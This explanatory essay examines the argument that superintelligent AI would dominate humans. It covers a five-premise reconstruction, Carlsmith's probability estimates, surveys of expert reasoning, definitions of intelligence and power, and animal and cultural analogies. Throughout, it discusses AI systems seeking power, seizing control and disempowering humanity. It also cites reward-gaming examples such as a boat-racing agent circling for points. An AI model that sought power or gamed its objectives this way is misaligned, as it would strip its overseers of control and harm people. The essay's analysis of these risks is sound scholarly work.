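# Would far more intelligent AI inevitably dominate humans? The argument, its assumptions and its critics

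## The argument from greater intelligence to domination

Many warnings about artificial intelligence are based on the argument that humans decide what happens to gorillas and chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so machines far more intelligent than humans would decide what happens to humans. Philosophers have developed this into longer arguments with explicit premises, and critics have attacked nearly all of those premises.

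AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us*, part of an introduction for newcomers, gives a short popular version of the argument. It uses "intelligence" to mean every trait that helps in making effective decisions, and argues that intelligence "confers a kind of power". Its first example is that people would win a war against chimpanzees, even at equal numbers, although chimpanzees are physically stronger. Its second is that an amateur cannot predict which moves the chess champion Magnus Carlsen will play, but can predict who will win.

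In the same text, a weak AI might simply obey, an AI of roughly human strength might make deals, and only a far stronger one might try to seize control. The passage also assumes from the start that the AI has already worked out that controlling the world would serve its aims. So even the short version of the argument requires the AI to have a motive and a reason to prefer seizing control to bargaining, as well as greater intelligence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) also make motive a condition in *Misalignment or misuse?*, where they write that an AI with enough of an advantage in intelligence would have the power to dominate people "if it wanted to".

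### The five premises

A superintelligence is an AI that is far better than the best humans at almost every kind of thinking that matters for getting things done. An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach some goal. A chess program is an agent in a very narrow sense, but a pocket calculator is not an agent at all. An agent is misaligned when its goals differ from those its makers or users intended.

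Misalignment requires neither malice nor consciousness. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini give two small examples in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of the arguments for catastrophic risk. In one, developers rewarded the wrong thing. They rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, expecting it to win races, but it learned to steer in circles where it could collect points indefinitely. In the other, the learned behaviour carried over badly to a new setting. A system that had learned to gather shields in a game with monsters kept gathering them where there were no monsters and the shields were useless.

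With these terms the argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI systems become far more capable than humans.
2. A large lead in capability becomes a lead in power that outweighs resources, numbers and incumbency.
3. At least one such system has goals that give it reason to subordinate humans.
4. No rival AI or coalition stops it.
5. It does better by taking control than by settling.

Conclusion: AI systems dominate humans, meaning that humans lastingly lose the ability to decide their own future because AI systems can override them.

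The popular version goes from premise 1 through premise 2 to the conclusion and leaves the rest unstated. This omission matters because premise 2 is only about ability. Even if premise 2 is true and a system gains what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination, that doesn't show what the system would do with its lead.

Bales and colleagues divide the argument a little differently, into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that would be catastrophic, and why anyone would build such systems. Their answer to the second question is broader than premise 2. AI systems might gain power through radically superior ability, but also because they are easy to copy, and a large population of merely capable AIs could hold a great deal of power if they cooperated. People may also give them power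 because they do useful work. None of the four questions directly covers whether rivals would step in, so premise 4 has to be stated separately.

Some critics also dispute premise 1. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) argues that nobody knows how to create such machines and that enlarging today's language models will not be nearly enough. He expects reckless experiments to cause "cyber mayhem" instead. If he is right, the argument does not apply at present, but the link from intelligence to domination is not weakened, because premises 2 to 5 concern what would happen if such systems existed.

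### Three outcomes under one name

Writers use "domination", "takeover" and "loss of control" loosely, for at least three different outcomes. The first is extinction. The second is a takeover that people survive but cannot reverse, in which AI systems seize control against human wishes, by force or deception. The third is loss of control without force, in which people hand over decisions to AI systems because the systems decide well, and eventually cannot take those decisions back.

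The five premises are not enough to show that humans would go extinct, because a system in full control might have no reason to kill anyone. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that an AI could harm people without hating them, since destruction could be useful to it if humans threatened its plans or competed with it for resources. But he also allows that developers could train a system not to hurt people directly and it might still seek power by other means, including peacefully selling valuable goods and services.

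The argument that humans could lose control without AI using force assumes less. It doesn't need premise 5, because nobody seizes power, and it needs only a weaker version of premise 3, something like a mismatch of goals that people notice too late. Bales and colleagues use the example of an army that lets AI run its drones. Such an army has begun to transfer power to AI without any machine having to plan it.

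Public statements do not consistently distinguish between these outcomes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, speaks of AI killing all humans, while his colleague Samuel Marks speaks of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". VandeHei and Allen (2026) report both statements in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count both extinction and permanent disenfranchisement as a "takeover catastrophe". Expert probabilities from such sources are therefore not directly comparable, because they refer to different events.

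### "Could", "probably would" and "inevitably would"

Versions of the claim differ in strength as well as content. The weakest is that superintelligent AI could dominate humans, which means the chance that all five premises hold together is too large to ignore. A stronger version is that it probably would, which puts that chance above one half. The claim that it inevitably would is much stronger still, because it means that once premise 1 comes true, domination follows whatever developers, governments and rival systems do.

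Most people who raise the alarm make the weakest of these claims. Hubinger said "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and he put the chance above 10% within a decade. Bales and colleagues advise readers to treat the arguments as trying to show that their conclusion is plausible, not that it is very probable or proven. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung say current research makes the route from misaligned goals to takeover credible, but that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

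The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, goes much further. Its document *The Problem* (2024) says human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. This is a claim about what would probably happen, and it is conditional, because *The Problem* also says that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. It quotes two figures from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer. In one interview he called a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number, and in April 2024 he put the existential threat above 50%. The time frames may differ, but such a wide spread in one expert's estimates suggests that these numbers are not firm.

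Rejecting "inevitably" does not dispose of the warnings, then. A one-in-ten chance of losing the future would justify a great deal of alarm.

### What five premises do to a probability

The probability that all five premises hold is the probability of premise 1, times the probability of premise 2 given premise 1, and so on down the list. Suppose each is 0.8 likely and they are independent, so that learning one is true tells you nothing about the others. Then the conclusion gets

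0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

By this calculation, someone who finds each of the five premises quite likely should find the conclusion much less likely. If each premise has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.59. For the product to reach 0.95, each premise needs a probability of about 0.99, and calling domination inevitable would require probabilities even closer to 1.

The usual objection is that the premises are not independent. If developers cannot control the goals of one superintelligent system (premise 3), they have probably failed with its rivals too, and misaligned rivals are a poor safeguard (premise 4). An enormous lead in capability would make premises 2, 4 and 5 all more likely. If each premise has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all five are true is about 0.33 when they are independent. It can be as high as 0.8 if the premises are always true or false together,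 and as low as zero if each is false in a different fifth of possible futures. The correlations described here raise the probability above 0.33, but how far depends on details that nobody has measured.

Another objection is that AI could come to dominate humans by several routes: through one highly intelligent system, through many ordinary ones, or through people handing over their authority. If three independent routes each had a probability of 0.33, the chance that at least one would lead to domination would be 1 − 0.67³, or about 0.70. Real routes would overlap, so this calculation overstates the chance, but a failed premise on one route would not by itself make humans safe.

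Nate Soares of MIRI has argued that the risk is more naturally disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough for catastrophe. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* similarly argues that asking how people avoid catastrophe biases risk estimates downward, because the real task is to reach a state where catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. If safety requires five separate successes, each with a probability of 0.8, the probability of safety is about 0.33 and that of catastrophe about 0.67. These figures are reversed if catastrophe is the outcome that requires all five steps. The disagreement is about whether humans keep control by default.

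### Carlsmith's estimate

In April 2021, Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to put numbers on such an argument. He split the case for catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a subjective probability, assuming the earlier steps were true.

| Carlsmith's step | Probability given the earlier steps | Nearest premise above |
|---|---|---|
| Building agents that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, and that understand what power would do for them, becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 1 |
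| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 1 |
| Agents that would seek power in unintended ways, yet look attractive to deploy, are much easier to build than agents that would not | 40% | 3 |
| Some deployed agents do seek power this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 3 and 5 |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently without power | 40% | 2 and 4 |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future | 95% | none (a judgement of value) |

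Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%. His low and high guesses for each step gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and he said his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%.

Only the last four steps bear on what superintelligent AI would do once people build it, and their probabilities multiply to just under 10%. Even that figure may be too low for superintelligence, because Carlsmith's agents need to beat humans only at "some set of tasks", and his 40% for permanent disempowerment covers systems that people might still contain. He says that later dates, or taking the arrival of sufficiently advanced systems for granted, would raise the numbers.

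He also anticipated much of the criticism. People may not fully imagine that the earlier steps are true, and so treat the steps as less correlated than they are. They also hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so adding steps lowers the total. And the conclusion can be true even if a step is false, so the product is a lower bound on the probability of catastrophe from power-seeking AI. To test for such effects, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence against such effects, because he had tried to keep his probabilities consistent across the versions. In a discussion attached to *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he defends the method by arguing that refusing to split a claim into parts can hide how many things must hold for it to be true. That seems correct. The list of steps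 is more useful than the total, because it shows which steps people with different totals disagree about.

### Who relies on the argument

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines how guests reasoned about AI in nearly all of the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast, from April 2018 to March 2026. The paper was first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026. Two language models independently extracted each guest's reasoning as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion, and another model reconciled the results. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sampled chains without reservation.

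The study found 209 conclusions about existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The argument that a gap in intelligence alone makes AI uncontrollable appeared in only 6 chains from 4 speakers. A fuller version, in which a superintelligence with misaligned goals displaces or eliminates humanity, appeared in 14 chains from 12 speakers. In another 7 chains, from 6 speakers, AI makes humans obsolete and takes over their role. So the pessimists among these guests more often supplied something like premise 3 than relied on the intelligence gap alone. The sample consists of one host's guests, many of them technologists, and the counts measure how often people used an argument, not how good it is.

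The optimists dispute particular premises. In ten chains, they deny that there is any credible near-term path to superintelligence (premise 1). In six, from five speakers, they argue that the drive to dominate comes from natural selection, so designed machines would lack it (premise 3). In three, they rely on rivalry among AIs to keep any one of them in check (premise 4). Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued along these lines that breakthroughs would spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage, and that people's own AI assistants would filter out manipulative ones. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy came closest to calling domination inevitable when he compared permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine.

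LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI capabilities will grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, and whether people could recover from a failure. Their dispute is typical of those in a study by Koçak and colleagues, which paired optimists with pessimists and identified the disagreements underlying each dispute. About 40% of these disagreements concerned cause and effect, 26% forecasts, 19% present or past facts, and 11% values.

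In September 2026 the argument reached a far larger audience when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about "superhuman systems" that would "acquire real power and resources" (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). His post drew more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar resignation post in 2024 (Fortune, 2026). Prominent AI researchers backed the warning, and the Pentagon rejected it (Constantin, 2026, *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*). Many American voters already believed in the danger, though few saw it as a top issue. In a poll of 3,008 voters that spring, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI among their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

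## What intelligence, power and domination mean

Premise 2 is that a large lead in capability becomes a lead in power. How plausible this sounds depends a good deal on what people mean by intelligence, since some definitions already include the ability to get one's way. The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "dominate" could mean that AI systems overrule people or only that they have the power to do so.

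### Three definitions of intelligence

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they summarized what many of these definitions share: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

An environment, in their sense, takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and a reward. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best plan is always to guess one head, but a good learner would notice biased coins and change its guesses. To combine an agent's results in many environments into one number, Legg and Hutter use the formula

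Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols mean:

- Υ(π) is the "universal intelligence" of the agent π, and an agent is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
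- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose E contained only two environments, the coin game with K = 2 and chess with K = 4. (Real programs would be far longer.) The weights are then 1/4 and 1/16. A flexible learner that scores 0.6 at the coin game and 0.4 at chess gets 1/4 × 0.6 + 1/16 × 0.4 = 0.175. A chess specialist that scores 0.1 at the coin game and 1.0 at chess gets 1/4 × 0.1 + 1/16 × 1.0 = 0.0875, half as much. Legg and Hutter use the same reasoning to rank IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

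Nobody can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence without providing a test for it. Worse, K depends on the programming language. If another language described chess in 2 bits and the coin game in 4, the specialist would score about 0.256 and the learner about 0.138, reversing their ranking. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that this problem is general and concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective". So the formula gives no fixed meaning to a claim such as "this machine is a thousand times more intelligent than a human".

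Bostrom defines intelligence more narrowly in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, whatever the ends are. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an imaginary man who cares about his future like anyone else, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. This man could still plan flawlessly, and Bostrom would call him highly intelligent. The definition covers the quality of the plans, but not whether the planner has the money, tools or helpers to carry them out.

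François Chollet, another AI researcher, objects to measuring intelligence by skill alone. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how hard it is to generalise from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up with more skill is the more intelligent. Chollet controls for these factors because developers can get high performance on almost any single task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He also rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale. He argues that intelligence can be measured only over a chosen range of tasks, and that for now the only sensible choice is the range humans care about. He sees no reason to think human efficiency is the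 upper limit.

Two people can rank differently depending on which of these definitions is used. A six-year-old may learn a new language more efficiently than her parents, which would make her more intelligent by Chollet's standard for that range of tasks. Her parents still achieve far more of their goals, and they have power over her, such as deciding when she goes to bed.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social and economic impact of AI at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (2026) that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, and that comparing machines with people is "a fool's errand". One of his readers questioned the relevance of this, since AI systems were plainly getting better at programming, writing and mathematics. The reader has a point, because Premise 1 is about capability, meaning what a system can do. It requires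 only that machines beat people at the tasks that matter, not that intelligence can be measured on a universal scale.

### How the definition changes premise 2

Suppose intelligence means success at reaching goals in any setting. An AI far better than humans at this would also be better in settings where it starts with little and people are trying to stop it. Premise 2 is then nearly true by definition.

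It is only nearly true, because even a perfect agent fails where no available action can succeed. Legg and Hutter's formula also gives complex environments so little weight that a planet with eight billion people, their armies and their courts counts for close to zero in the sum. An agent could therefore have a very high Υ and still do badly on Earth.

On this reading, premise 1 becomes the uncertain one, because a machine that excels on tests may not have the ability in question. Kaplan points out that a machine can pass the bar exam, which is largely about recalling the law, without being competent to practise. The exam also doesn't put the candidate up against an opponent who wants them to fail.

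If intelligence means reasoning skill, tests are much better evidence that a machine has it, but premise 2 needs separate support. A system could reason far better than any living mathematician and still have almost no power if it ran on one computer with no network connection, owned nothing, controlled no machines and exchanged text with a single operator, who could switch it off. Anyone who defends premise 2 has to explain how such a system would gain power, perhaps by talking the operator into connecting it to the internet.

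Under the goal-achievement reading, the theorems do not establish whether this system is superintelligent. It is superintelligent only if it could reach its goals from this poor starting position, which for most goals would mean getting out. This reading protects premise 2, but only by excluding every system that stays stuck. Under Chollet's definition, the question is how quickly the system could learn persuasion from a few conversations. Even an excellent learner needs some experience, and the operator controls how much it gets.

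In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully. They argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, because an agent's performance generally does not carry over to a different context. On this view, the theorem prover would have no fixed level of intelligence on its own. If it were given a bank account and a thousand human assistants, it could do much more with the same program. If they are right, whoever chooses a system's context partly determines what it can do.

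Changing the definition of intelligence does not change the overall probability. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that AI comes to reason far better than humans, and a 0.5 chance that this lead would bring a lead in power. The chance of both is 0.45. If intelligence instead means the ability to achieve goals, premise 1 already includes the lead in power, so premise 1 has a probability of about 0.45 and premise 2 of nearly 1, which gives the same product. Combining the 0.9 from the first definition with the 1 from the second would overstate the probability.

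Mike Brock, who writes the newsletter *Notes from the Circus*, complains of something very similar in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* (September 2026). In the podcast interviews that annoyed him, "better at a task" turns into "generally smarter", and "generally smarter" into "able to pursue a future of its own choosing". By the time the guests start discussing extinction, he writes, "several separate claims have been compressed into a comparative adjective". Brock wants them to identify what the machine can accomplish and then explain how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. This is a fair demand, and proponents try to meet it in longer versions of the argument. His objection is a reason not to use "smarter" as a shortcut, but it doesn't settle whether premise 2 is true.

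An earlier essay, *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), similarly argues that Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses "intelligence" to mean sometimes the ability to do nearly all the mental tasks humans can do, sometimes a single quantity like IQ, and sometimes skill at planning. An AI with the full human range of abilities would very likely be good at hacking, persuasion and research. But with so many separate abilities, it may have no single quantity to increase when it improves itself, and Bostrom's argument for rapid self-improvement seems to need one. An AI with only planning skill would not automatically be able to charm anyone.

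A commenter replied that an AI could improve several abilities at once. The ambiguity is easy to fix, at least for premise 2. Defenders can use the broad meaning of intelligence throughout, including persuasion and strategy, and accept that premise 1 then covers all of those abilities.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to avoid the term intelligence, which they call a slippery concept in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They divide it into capability and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that power is what matters for AI's effects on the world. Money, machines, allies, legal rights and positions of trust all provide power. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more human work to consist of directing AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*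 (2025) restates their thesis that a long causal chain connects gains in capability to effects on society, and that benefits and risks arrive when people deploy AI.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a similar distinction between intelligence and power in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across many domains but, when challenged, concedes that this would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. Patel thinks that power comes mostly from the authority and trust to make many people cooperate. Donald Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate.

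The Stalin example counts against a definition based on what people actually achieve, but not against Legg and Hutter's measure, which puts every agent in the same position within each environment and averages over a vast number of environments. Stalin had one career in one country, with a party and a secret police behind him. Legg and Hutter also separate good choices from good outcomes. In their example, a questioner points to one $10 note after another and hands each over if the player answers "yes". By round 13 any sensible player answers "yes" again, but this time the questioner shoots the player. A less intelligent player who had missed the pattern might have answered "no" and lived.

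Defenders of premise 2 reply that intelligence is a means of acquiring power. Bostrom says a more intelligent agent has more "cognitive resourcefulness" for pursuing any goal it has, and for many goals a good plan would include getting money and allies. A reader who replied to Patel imagined thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI working together, with a great physicist's understanding of nature and Trump's feel for people. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, earning money, persuading and hacking are capabilities that can produce power.

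This is a good reason not to assume that an AI's power would stay fixed at whatever people first gave it. But it doesn't show how much power a given amount of ability would bring, or who would hold it. Patel mentions Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, with many people like him, built a global empire. His ability created a great deal of power, but other people held it. An AI's inventions might likewise enrich the company that runs it. The dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is therefore about whether a very capable AI could keep the power it creates when many of the steps depend on a human's signature, payment or trust.

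### Domination without interference

The political philosopher Philip Pettit has the most developed account of domination. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes his 1997 definition, under which one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the stronger party can choose it at will, without having to take account of the interests or opinions of those affected. In later work Pettit calls such interference "uncontrolled", because the person affected has no control over it.

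On this account, having the capacity to dominate is enough, even if nobody ever uses it. Pettit's example is a bridled horse whose rider lets it go wherever it pleases. The horse is not free, because it can do so only as long as the rider allows it. By contrast, the laws of a well-run democracy interfere with people all the time without dominating them, because citizens can contest the laws and ultimately remove the government.

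Sparrow applies this to a superintelligence that cares about human welfare. Such a system might never harm anyone, but if it could override people whenever it wanted, they would be like the pets of a kind owner. He argues that this would be true even if developers could guarantee that the system would never want to harm people. Preserving human freedom would require making the system unable to act against people, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

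If Sparrow is right, the argument for domination doesn't need AI systems to have hostile or misaligned goals (premise 3) or a reason to prefer control to a settlement (premise 5). It still requires that the systems be capable, that they have a lead in power and that no one could check them (premises 1, 2 and 4). If the premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the probability that all the required premises hold rises from about 0.33 to about 0.51.

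The conclusion also becomes weaker, since people dominated in this sense might live long, comfortable lives without any interference. The threshold for this kind of domination is low. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that AI already subjects its users to arbitrary and unaccountable power, which is far less severe than humanity as a whole losing its future.

The philosopher Morgan Luck doubts that this kind of domination would be so bad. In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), he points out that Sparrow's reasoning also applies to God, who could interfere at will and whom nobody could overthrow. Anyone who would be glad for a perfectly good God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, Luck says he does not think the loss of freedom would make a superintelligence bad, provided that it tried to leave people as much freedom as possible while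 keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons. A follower of Pettit could accept the conclusion about God. Luck's proviso also makes premise 3 relevant again, because the system would need to have the right goals.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether institutions could remove the domination. He imagines a superintelligence with a limited public role, such as checking compliance with treaties. Its mandate needs regular renewal, humans have a legal right to suspend or dissolve it, and it at least tries to do its job. Rost tests this arrangement against six requirements from political theory and AI safety, and finds structural failures on four. Better design might fix two, which are the tendency of the system's mandate to expand and the danger of relying on a single system. He thinks existing theory has no answer for the other two, public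 justification and non-domination.

His argument about non-domination starts with central banks. Legislators can tolerate an independent central bank because they can see whether it meets its inflation target, question its officials and change its mandate. A legal right to override a superintelligence would be of little use if nobody could enforce it or tell when to use it. The usual remedies for a dominating institution are to replace its officials or restructure its oversight, but these fail when the domination comes from the gap in ability itself. An opaque central bank can still answer to a committee. With a superintelligence, public justification, accountability and the power to contest decisions would fail together, because they all depend on people being able to understand and judge what the system does.

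Rost raises the objection that he has assumed his conclusion by applying democratic standards to something that by definition is more capable than any citizen. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so they are not designed to fail everything. This answers only part of the objection, because he calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual safeguards to work. The failure of those safeguards follows almost automatically from that definition. The substantive empirical question is whether a superintelligence would have to create such a gap. Rost also considers only a single system, and he allows that several superintelligences with different objectives, each checking the others, could change his findings on non-domination.

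## Comparisons with animals, with other people and with organisations

However people define intelligence, premise 2 needs evidence that a large lead in ability brings a lead in power. Nobody has yet watched a superintelligence compete with humanity, so writers on both sides look instead at animals, people of unequal ability, and organisations that can do more than any one person.

### The gorilla comparison

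Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. Bostrom argues that humanity's fate would come to depend on a machine superintelligence in the same way. *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford Martin School's short description of his book, presents this argument.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, calls this comparison the "gorilla problem". The ancestors of humans and gorillas split about ten million years ago, and the human branch became more intelligent. According to You On AI's *Stuart Russell*, he asks why people who create something substantially more intelligent than themselves would fare any better than the gorillas. He worries about a capable machine whose objective leaves out human flourishing. In an interview,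 AI Podcast's *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, he says that the problem with making something smarter than you is easy to see, and that Alan Turing lectured on it in 1951.

The gorilla comparison is an argument from analogy based on one case. That case proves that a species can lose control of its future to another that mostly bears it no ill will. Even where people protect gorillas, the protection lasts only as long as people choose, which is close to what Pettit means by domination.

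One case cannot show how often a lead in intelligence has this effect. People will also design AI, choose its goals and test it before releasing it, whereas gorillas did none of this with humans. The description of Bostrom's book calls this chance to make the first move humanity's one advantage. An AI would at first depend on people for electricity and hardware, while early humans didn't depend on gorillas for anything. The difference in speed makes the human position look worse, because the human lead over gorillas took millions of years to develop and an AI's lead over humans might take only a few years.

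### Cases where the smarter animal does not rule

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, looks for evidence beyond the single case of humans. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the lions and leopards that share their habitat, yet they don't rule them, and big cats quite often kill chimpanzees. The post finds no general pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the rest. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes a more extreme comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), writing that elephants "do not rule gnats" and have no obviously greater control over the environment.

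Elephants and gnats hardly compete, so an elephant has little to win. Leopards and chimpanzees are a better test, because leopards do threaten chimpanzees. Together the cases suggest that extra intelligence brings little control until an animal passes some threshold, and that only humans have passed it. According to the LessWrong post, it is an open question whether there is a second threshold above the human level, and there is no reason to be 90% confident that there is one.

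The web developer Maciej Cegłowski gives examples of humans losing to animals in his talk *Superintelligence* (2016). In the 1930s, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were troubling farmers, but the birds scattered and frustrated the campaign. He also asks how Stephen Hawking would have got an unwilling cat into a carrier. However well Hawking modelled the cat's behaviour, he could not have talked it into the carrier, and Cegłowski thinks an AI on a server, with no body, would be in a similar position. Albert Einstein, who had a working body, would have had to use brute force, and the cat might still have resisted him.

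These examples show that a more intelligent side can fail at a particular task, especially when it has little time or won't commit many resources, but they are weak evidence against domination. The emus survived, but they had no control over where Australians put their farms. The cat may win the struggle in the kitchen, but its owner still decides where it lives, what it eats and whether it has kittens. People, unlike cats, understand language and regularly act on what strangers write to them, so an AI that could only send messages would have many more ways to influence them than Hawking had to influence a cat.

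### Culture and coordination

The most serious objection to the gorilla comparison is that it gives the wrong explanation of human power. Grace imagines Alice, a Stone Age genius, and Bob, an average American today, who is less intelligent than Alice but much more powerful. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean, along with furniture, electronics and information.

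Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived in the time between them, who shared their small discoveries and saved them up. Bob also belongs to a far better coordinated society. Alice might attend an occasional meeting of several tribes, while Bob has banks, instant messages and the internet. Grace adds that geniuses within Bob's society live much as other people do.

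Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, has done much of the research behind this view. Part of his evidence is the fate of explorers. In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 Americans across the Isthmus of Darien, in Panama, against the advice of the local Cuna people. They were experienced frontiersmen, but when their fishhook broke they could not make a usable replacement. They poisoned themselves with plants and animals they did not recognise, and six of them died before a British survey team, with Cuna guides, found the rest. The Cuna had lived well in the same forest for centuries, as had several species of monkey, which have much smaller brains than humans.

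The Cuna had knowledge that no individual among them had worked out alone. Sometimes nobody in a society understands why a practice works. Cooks in parts of the Americas traditionally add wood ash to maize, which releases the vitamin niacin and so prevents pellagra, a dangerous deficiency disease. When researchers asked why they did this, people said it was their custom. Henrich argues that generations of copying, small changes and selection can produce tools and habits better than anything one person could invent, and that larger and better connected populations do this faster.

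The writer David Chapman argues in *Better without AI* that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, and he attributes them to cultural evolution because innate intelligence apparently did not rise. One reader quotes this passage under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, and another dates *Homo sapiens* to roughly 200,000 years ago, farming to 12,000 and writing to 5,000. On those figures, humans have farmed for only the last 6% of their existence.

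Chapman probably overstates this. Stone Age people had already settled most of the continents, which chimpanzees never did, and a third reader points out that these people depended on cooking and other techniques learned from each other. But better brains don't easily explain the later growth in power. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, compare Archimedes with Newton, who needn't have been any smarter but had many more predecessors to learn from. Differences in power between peoples, such as those behind the Spanish and Portuguese conquests, don't require a difference in native intelligence either.

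Grace argues that people who expect a somewhat superhuman AI to invent better weapons by itself should compare it with the whole Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, rather than with one person. About a hundred thousand people worked on the project for several years, so Grace puts the error at a factor of about a hundred thousand. John von Neumann, an exceptionally able mathematician, joined the project, and this "did not reduce it to an afternoon". Someone twice as clever as everyone else can afford a larger share of the technology that everyone else is buying, but doesn't get technology that is twice as good.

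This damages the gorilla comparison less than it first seems, because chimpanzees have had just as long to build a civilisation but have not done so. Something about individual human minds made the accumulation of knowledge possible. Bostrom says that the human brain lets people accumulate information over the generations far better than any other species can, and he also credits farming, denser populations and the faster spread of ideas. Magnus Vinding still thinks the brain gets far too much credit. In his *Response to a Conversation on "Intelligence"* (2017), he calls it "just part of the story", but the same exchange includes the suggestion that a species needs a certain level of intelligence before it can benefit from culture at all.

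The objection does change which ability matters. Henrich believes that the human capacity for culture is "a specialized product of natural selection" rather than simply a by-product of intelligence, according to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023). If so, humans overtook the other apes chiefly because they were better at learning from one another. An AI that reasoned brilliantly but could not draw on others' knowledge might resemble Alice more than Bob.

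### Whether AI systems can inherit human culture

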